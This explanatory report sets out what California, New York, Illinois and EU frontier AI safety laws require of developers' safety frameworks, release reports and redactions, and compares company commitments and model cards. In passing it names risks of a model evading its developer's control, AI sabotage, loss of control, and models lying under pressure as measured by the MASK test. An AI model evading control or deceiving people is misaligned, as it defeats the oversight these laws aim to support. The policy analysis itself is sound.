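# What frontier AI safety disclosure laws require, and how compliance could be verified

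## What are frontier safety disclosure laws, and whom do they cover?

Frontier safety disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell the public or a government office how they assess and manage the most serious risks from those models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes related duties. The American laws mostly let each company decide how safe a model must be before release, but require it to publish that decision and keep to it.

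A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A safety framework is a company's published protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, usually with thresholds that trigger extra precautions. A model card, which some companies call a system card, is the document a company issues with a new model to describe its intended uses and test results. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an example involving all three. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that several biology evaluations indicated the models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, which would cross the company's own "high" risk threshold.

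### From company promises to statute

Companies wrote the first frameworks before any law required one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published policies before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that sixteen companies signed a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit. More companies joined later, as the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows.

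The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, listed the signatories' main promises. Each company would publish a framework, name the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. None of the three state laws directly requires the last of these. That promise legally binds a company only if the company has put it in its own framework.

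Adherence was uneven. An undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had yet to publish a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed frameworks that twelve developers had published by December 2025. Companies could also rewrite their policies at any time, and METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's.

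California's first attempt, SB 1047, went well beyond disclosure. Introduced in February 2024, the bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. According to the archived text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol that met a standard of reasonable care. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing "critical harm" and, from 2026, required them to hire an independent auditor every year.

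Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on cost and computing power would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring where and how a system was used, and for not being based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He nevertheless wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that California should not wait for a catastrophe.

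That same month Newsom asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of what the state should do. The resulting California Report (Bommasani et al., June 2025) took no position on any bill, but set out a principle it called "trust but verify". Under this principle, policy should draw on developers' expertise because they understand their models better than anyone else. But developers also have a commercial interest in the answer, so somebody independent must be able to check their claims. The report based its argument partly on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which held evidence about their products' harms that the public lacked. Outside assessment might have brought that evidence to light sooner. The report added that it did not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

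The report also drew on contemporary evidence. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, major developers averaged 47% on risks and 31% on mitigations. The companies' own reports had also grown more worrying in the months since the veto. In May 2025, Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These company reports partly meet Newsom's demand for evidence, though the companies produced them themselves. The report recommended outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events, and it warned that transparency often falls short of accountability without a means of verification.

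Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models and has no shutdown or audit requirement. It keeps the computing threshold that Newsom had criticised, probably because a crude threshold matters less when crossing it obliges a company to publish documents than when it exposes the company to a prohibition. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

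It is debatable how much of the California Report's call for verification survived in SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, also co-wrote the California Report. Outside assessment was that report's main means of verification, but SB 53 does not require it. Large developers must only describe their approach to it and disclose how far outsiders took part.

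New York and Illinois followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in late 2025. In March 2026 an amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original article with one that closely tracks California's wording. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on 6 July 2026 and said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling, Capitol News Illinois reported. Where the two earlier laws differed, Illinois legislators generally took the stricter version, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and they restored the yearly audit that California had dropped with SB 1047. The firm sees a de facto national standard emerging. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that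 changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### Which models and which companies

All three state laws define a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A foundation model is one that a developer has trained on broad data, designed for general output and made adaptable to many tasks. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run has ended. Computing power used to run the finished model does not count. But Bommasani and colleagues observed that developers had begun to get large improvements by letting models compute for longer while answering, and that less training was needed to reach a given level of performance. Some models below a fixed threshold will therefore be as capable as models that once exceeded it. Outsiders also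 cannot easily tell whether a particular model has passed the threshold.

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, or starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, even if it releases nothing. The laws can therefore cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

The heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold applies to the company's revenue, although the Daily Herald described the Illinois Act as covering models that generate more than $500 million a year, which would be a much narrower law. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory qualifies as large if its corporate group has enough revenue. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little does not qualify, however capable its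 model is. It needs no safety framework, but it must still publish a basic release report and report critical safety incidents, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

No official list of the companies covered exists yet. From 2027, New York and Illinois will each require large frontier developers to file a statement of their identity, offices and principal owners, and will each publish the names of those that have filed. SB 53 has no equivalent.

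### Which risks

The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk, and nearly every duty depends on it. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work on the model, or its storage, use or deployment of it, must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, and it must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

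- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or, had a human done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Each part of this definition excludes some harms. A thousand separate frauds that together cost over $1 billion would not qualify, because they are not a single incident. On a plain reading, the second item does not cover a cyberattack in which a hacker directs a model step by step, however much it destroys, because the hacker is supplying human oversight. SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" was broader. It included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model had only provided precise instructions, set the damage threshold at $500 million, and ended with a catch-all for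 other harms of comparable gravity.

The California Legislature also expressly excluded risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. The Legislature also excluded lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. New York and Illinois copied all of these exclusions. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage either, as the New York State Senate text specifies. Disinformation, discrimination and job losses are outside the definition altogether.

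### Four kinds of duty

The first kind of duty is to publish. A large frontier developer must post its safety framework on its website, and any frontier developer must post a release report when it deploys a new model. A smaller developer's report covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can.

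Developers send other information to a government office in confidence. Large developers send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. These filings are exempt from the states' public records laws.

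A large frontier developer must also comply with its own framework, and a state attorney general can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The company decides nearly all of the framework's content, within topics the legislature chose. Two companies with similar models can therefore have quite different obligations under the same statute, with fewer for the company that promised less.

The laws also forbid a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer may not mislead anyone about its compliance with its framework. A statement made in good faith and on reasonable grounds does not violate these rules, even if it turns out to be wrong. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against covered employees who report dangers or violations. DLA Piper pointed out that the RAISE Act contains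 no such protection.

### The four regimes compared

The European rules came first. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Act has no revenue test. It also differs in who receives the disclosures. Bommasani and colleagues noted that only information about training data and copyright policies is public, while the rest goes to European and national authorities and to the firms that build on a model. The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet the duties on systemic risk.

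| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations (presumption of systemic risk) |
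| Revenue test for the fuller duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish framework and release reports; file internal-use summaries; report incidents within 15 days; follow the framework; no false statements or retaliation | As California, but incidents within 72 hours, an ownership filing and no employee protection | As California, but incidents within 72 hours, an ownership filing and a yearly audit | Evaluate models; assess and reduce systemic risk; document it for the authorities; report serious incidents; secure the model |
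| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the Attorney General | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No |

In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the clauses on the framework and the audit each begin on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives that date for both, while DLA Piper mentions the delay only for the audit. The clauses on release reports, internal-use summaries and false statements have no date of their own, so they appear to start with the Act itself in 2027. For a year, then, a large developer will have to summarise for Illinois the assessments it made under a framework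 that Illinois does not yet require. In practice it will already have a framework, because California has required one since January 2026.

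## What must a published safety framework say, and must the company follow it?

A large frontier developer's safety framework must cover ten topics, but the company even decides how dangerous a model must be before extra precautions apply.

### Ten topics and no minimum standard

SB 53's list appears in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. The company must describe how it "approaches" each of the following:

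1. building national, international and industry-consensus standards into its framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to identify models whose capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and mitigations when it decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the effectiveness of the mitigations;
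6. revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when it has changed a model enough to owe the public a new release report;
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organising its internal governance so that staff carry out these processes;
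10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use.

None of these items sets a minimum standard. A company must have thresholds, but it can set them so high that no model will reach them for years. It must explain how it reviews safety results before a release, but the statute doesn't require a bad result to block the release. A company that hardly ever uses outside testers could apparently satisfy the fifth item by describing that practice. Legislators knew this when they voted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for members, explained that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and asked developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk.

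The first topic shows how little a company may need to write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53, describes its approach as "informed by" emerging standards and names two, ISO 42001 and the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. That tells readers what OpenAI has consulted, but it doesn't commit the company to conform to either.

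Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". That is a fair description of the ten topics a framework must cover, but it leaves out the company's duty to carry out the intentions it discloses.

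New York copied the topics but changed the wording. From January 2027, a framework must describe "in detail how" the developer "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate text. A company could arguably describe its "approach" to a problem by setting out a philosophy, whereas "handles" suggests actual practice. The words "in detail" also give the attorney general grounds to object to a thin framework, because New York penalises a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". Requiring detail doesn't set a standard for the content, so a company can still describe a lax threshold in detail. But it must comply with the details it publishes, so New York's wording should produce more specific obligations.

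The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 required much more. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison of the two versions, notes that the original required developers to specify protections against "critical harm", detail their testing procedures and designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The original also barred them from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The March 2026 amendment removed all of these requirements. It left the new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules, which the agency administering SB 53 does not have. The office could use that power to define "in detail".

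### The duty to comply with one's own framework

A large developer must comply with its own framework, so what the company writes there becomes legally binding. Some of these commitments are much easier to enforce than others.

OpenAI writes in its framework that it will not deploy a model whose residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) exceeds acceptable levels, unless it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. If OpenAI released a model that it had itself judged too risky, it would violate SB 53. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a risk threshold. To prove a breach, the attorney general would probably need internal records showing that the company acted against its own conclusion.

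OpenAI also says it documents why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. This promise is more modest and easier to enforce, because OpenAI would break its framework by releasing a model without this document, however safe the model was.

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

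Which document counts as the framework also matters, because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written one for regulators and kept an older policy alongside it. In December 2025 Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. It said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond or differ from the law. OpenAI published its own compliance document on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) called its existing Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. It designed the new document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the same text serves as the public summary that the EU's Code of Practice calls for.

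A company can thus keep its more ambitious promises in a document that it does not regard as legally binding. An attorney general could dispute that view, because the statute defines a framework by its content, not its title, and a voluntary policy may well fit the definition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, not in any statutory sense, and that Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents. Anthropic could cite this footnote in response, but it is unclear whether a court would accept the argument.

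### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that changes nothing is enough. If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The statute does not define "material" or set a standard for the justification, so a company could presumably justify a change by saying that its competitors do less.

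The 30 days seem to run from the modification itself. On that reading, a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and tell the public several weeks later. But the company must also comply with the framework it has published, so the old rule arguably binds it until the new one is public. The text is unclear on this point. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter because it commits the company to publishing each new version on or before the day it takes effect and logging the differences.

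An episode from 2025 shows why such a rule is useful. In March, Anthropic dropped its original commitment to define the evaluations for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The policy's changelog recorded the decision, but the summary on Anthropic's page of policy updates mentioned only what the company had added. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. The article later carried a clarification that a marked-up PDF linked from the page did discuss the change. If SB 53 had applied and the change had counted as material, Anthropic would have had to publish a reason for it.

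A much larger change followed on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

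In return, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, it assesses the overall danger from its models and whether the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as "hard commitments".

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, so if it is right about which document SB 53 governs, the justification rule did not apply. Anthropic (2026) still published its reasons the same day. Two months earlier, the company had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not "quietly" abandon their commitments as competition intensified. The rewrite was public, but it shows that a company can fully meet a demand for openness and still withdraw a central promise.

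Later revisions in 2026 strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed guaranteed internal access to the unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The July version also requires the company to disclose that it has made redactions.

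### False and misleading statements

The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework is not expressly limited to documents that the law requires, so it should also cover blog posts, interviews and voluntary policies. A company may be free to drop ambitious promises it made outside the framework the law requires, but if those promises concern catastrophic risk, it is not allowed to lie about whether it is currently keeping them.

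In September 2025, legislators responded to opponents' concerns with a round of amendments, which added the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The statement must meet both conditions, so a company that sincerely called its model safe after careless testing could still be liable.

A company can rarely be held to vague statements. It is hard to prove that "appropriate" mitigations were not appropriate, and a sentence beginning "we expect" is false only if the company did not expect what it said it did.

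### What the companies have promised

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU law governs. These companies' commitments differ in how firmly they bind. A commitment is testable if someone with access to the company's records could tell whether the company kept it. A conditional commitment binds only after some event has happened, and often the company itself decides whether it has. A statement of intent describes what the company hopes or expects to do.

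The xAI figures come from *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic's wording comes from its voluntary policy, so, unlike OpenAI's, it may not be enforceable.

| Topic | Testable | Conditional | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | xAI, according to the Future of Life Institute: its model will answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | Anthropic: treats its threshold for automated AI research as crossed if it determines that models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or that automation has plausibly led to a doubling in the pace of AI progress | OpenAI: its tiers for loss of control, apart from self-improvement, "remain exploratory" |
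| Mitigations | Anthropic: will keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now | OpenAI: will not deploy a model with more than acceptable risk unless it adds sufficient mitigations. Anthropic: will delay a highly capable model until it has a strong safety argument, if clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have such a model | Anthropic: expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendations on basic chemical and biological misuse, without a guarantee |
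| Outside review | Anthropic: will commission a third-party review of its procedural compliance about once a year | Anthropic: will obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions | Anthropic: will "work toward" regular outside review. OpenAI: outside experts inform its decisions on acceptable risk "as available and appropriate" |

Most of the testable promises concern procedures or existing protections. Promises about holding back a dangerous model are nearly all conditional, and the company judges whether the conditions are met. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether its conditions about competitors are met and will have to use its best judgment.

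A company can make a testable promise that is easy to keep. MASK measures whether a model will lie under pressure, and a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass xAI's threshold. The biology and chemistry threshold is stricter, but outsiders cannot rerun the test because xAI uses an internal set of questions, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

The Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 that Meta's threshold depended on whether a model could "uniquely enable" a complete catastrophic scenario. A model would therefore seem to fall below the threshold if a rival's model offered the same help. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such exemption. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "critical capability levels", at which, without mitigations, a model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Like OpenAI's tiers, these were mainly verbal descriptions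 that the company had to interpret.

Frameworks can define thresholds more exactly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template keyed to SB 53 and the EU code, includes a threshold for a model that can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the imaginary company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Two competent testers would have a fair chance of agreeing on whether a model had crossed this threshold. They would have more trouble agreeing about OpenAI's highest cyber tier, which a model can reach by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. METR presents its example only as a form that a commitment could take, not as sufficient for safety.

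### Does enforcement reward vague promises?

If the state penalises a company for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to make fewer of them and to word them loosely. Companies can loosen precise promises even without a penalty, as Anthropic did before SB 53. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed the requirements it had missed. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and in one field its tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy specified. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed "more flexibility" in its policies and better tracking of compliance. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months and replaced the numerical buffer with a more general requirement.

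SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for lapses of this kind when they breach a legal framework. That is small for a company with revenue above $500 million, but a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules could cost it more.

Anthropic also had good technical reasons for the changes. Testing every three months had left its teams less time to improve their methods, and nobody could confidently predict the right size for the buffer. Some vagueness in these documents reflects real ignorance about how to measure the risks. There is also no evidence that SB 53 caused the retreat of February 2026. Anthropic attributed it to competition, and it affected a policy the company considers voluntary. The separate compliance documents are better evidence for the argument because they roughly match what it predicts. OpenAI wrote its enforceable framework to meet the legal baseline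 and put the practices that go further in another document.

Defenders of the law can reply that publishing a framework exposes its vagueness. Companies' published promises were always meant to work partly through pressure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, describes the first goal as creating "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. Publication also lets outsiders compare companies, as the Future of Life Institute did with xAI's numerical limits and other companies' verbal ones. The institute found no public framework for three of the companies it examined.

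Comparing companies' safety commitments can lower standards as well as raise them. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. But it dropped its unconditional promise because it feared that rivals would not make the same one. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's policy rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

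The justification rule gives some protection to precise promises already in a company's framework, because the company must explain removing them. But a company whose framework was vague from the start has nothing to explain. A cautious lawyer might advise against adding a specific commitment, because the company would have to publicly justify dropping it later.

GovAI also defends accepting weaker promises, because it thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. The public does learn more from a modest promise that the company keeps than from an ambitious one that it will drop under pressure. This defence works for Anthropic's schedule of Risk Reports, because anyone can check whether a report came out on time, but it is much weaker for a promise to keep risk "acceptable" when the company decides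 what that means.

New York's requirement for detail addresses vagueness more directly than publication or the justification rule does, because from January 2027 a framework without enough detail may itself be a violation. A company that writes one framework for both states would then also have to follow, in California, the details it included to satisfy New York.

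## What must a company disclose when it releases a model?

A large frontier developer must use its release report to summarise what it found when it applied its safety framework to the model being released. The framework itself sets out how the company plans to handle all its frontier models. The release report is the only public document required by the state laws that has to contain risk findings about a particular model.

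### Seven facts and four summaries

The California Legislature requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish seven facts with a new model: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Most of this would appear in ordinary product documentation, and hardly any of it concerns danger. Amendments to the bill gave smaller developers this lighter report, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

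A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk it carried out under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- the other steps it took to fulfil the framework for this model.

New York and Illinois copied both lists. None of the three states' laws specifies how detailed a summary must be. A company need not state how many questions a test contained, how many experts rated the model or what score it would have considered worrying. The first summary also depends on the company's framework, so a company that promised few assessments will have few to report. The statute encourages but doesn't require developers to match or exceed industry best practice.

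A company can meet the duty by including the information in a larger document, and SB 53 mentions system cards and model cards. The leading companies could therefore keep the format they already used. This makes compliance easier, but the required information can be hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, and the law doesn't require the company to mark which of them contain the four summaries.

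### When a report is due

The developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, but Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the company had still not published a model card. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google then issued a brief card, and on 27 June, about three months after the model's release, it published the more detailed version that researchers later studied. A company that did this today with a model above the computing threshold would violate SB 53.

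The New York State Senate text defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so safety testers can examine it before any report exists. The Illinois General Assembly also excluded access for researching the model. Use inside the company isn't deployment either, because no third party is involved.

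A restricted release can still be a deployment. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, but they use it for their own work, so the duty should apply. A preview programme for business customers is harder to classify, because the company could say that the customers are evaluating the model even if they already use it for work. Whether the programme counts as a deployment would depend on the "primary purpose" of the access, which the company is best placed to describe.

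A developer must also produce a new report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The laws don't define that phrase, so each large developer effectively sets its own criteria, which it must explain in its framework.

Companies now revise models so often that the choice matters. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026. But in 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google would release a more complete safety report only "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, objected that a fine-tuned version can behave very differently from the model it came from. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". The state laws define a frontier model by computing power, so a company can't decide whether a model qualifies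 by choosing a label, but outsiders can seldom check how much computing power it used.

### What a company may redact

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. These rules are the same in all three states.

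The security case for redacting some details is strong. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, accepts that publishing certain details could help people misuse a model. Developers may also want to keep test questions private so that the questions don't end up in training data and spoil the test. Disclosing elicitation methods, which draw the best performance out of a model, might help an attacker or a competitor.

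But many of the details that readers need aren't sensitive. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 report. OpenAI tested o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find faults in laboratory procedures, and reported 59% for both o3 and the earlier o1. It disclosed that each question had one correct choice, but did not explain how this format might affect the result. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran a harder format in which a model must identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this skill. A sentence about the limits of the easier format would have helped them and revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

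Similarly, Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and his co-authors compared the model's scores with published scores for human experts and found that it outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They cautioned that the human scores on one test came from a harder format.

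As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, any material that really is dangerous, and print that body's statement in the model report. The state laws don't require this. The five-year retention rule may eventually help an investigator, and auditors in Illinois will see unredacted versions from 2028, but neither measure gives the public any information when a model comes out. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects more broadly to the growing use of private disclosure in recent laws and voluntary commitments, arguing that private disclosure can't by itself create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does.

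The redaction rule also has a gap. It applies when a company removes information from a document, but the law requires only summaries, so a company can leave the information out from the start. It then has no redaction to describe or justify to the public, and arguably nothing it must retain.

Some of the evidence behind a release report may also be in another document. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic concludes that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its AI research. It bases this partly on internal measures in its August Risk Report, but says it redacted many of them from the public version because they are sensitive. Readers of the card know roughly what kind of evidence Anthropic used, but can't see how close the pace came to doubling.

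### Two model cards from 2026

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind published *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) in August.

The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because Anthropic's card describes its most capable model at the time, while Gemini 3.7 Flash is a cheaper model. Google's card also gives no figure for training compute, so the state laws may not cover the model. Google DeepMind says it puts its full results in separate safety reports and only summarises them in its cards. The card links to one of these reports, which may supply some of the details below.

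Both companies used red teaming, in which people try to get harmful help from a model. The table shows what each card includes about chemical and biological weapons.

| | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Red teaming by experts and non-experts, a team exercise for biologists, and five types of automated test | Expert red teaming on two scenarios; no description of other tests |
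| Sample sizes | Eight attempts per model on an RNA design test and in each condition of a virus-shell test with 1,000 sequences; no question count for the Virology Capabilities Test | None |
| Thresholds | A numerical mark for each automated test; a verbal definition of each overall risk level | Named capability levels and "alert thresholds", with no numbers |
| Expert baselines | An average expert score of 0.221 on the virology test; 57 skilled participants on the RNA test | A comparison with "web baselines", without scores |
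| Outside participants | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science, the Center for AI Safety, Dyno Therapeutics, Frontier Design Group | None named |
| Results | Scores, expert ratings and written findings | A short verdict on each capability level |

Anthropic discloses enough for readers to follow much of its reasoning. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two tasks that involve planning how to acquire a dangerous virus, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than double the expert average. On a test of designing DNA fragments that could slip past gene synthesis companies' screening, it fully succeeded for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. Anthropic concluded that the model may be able to significantly help someone with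 basic technical training make a known weapon, and it applied the corresponding safeguards.

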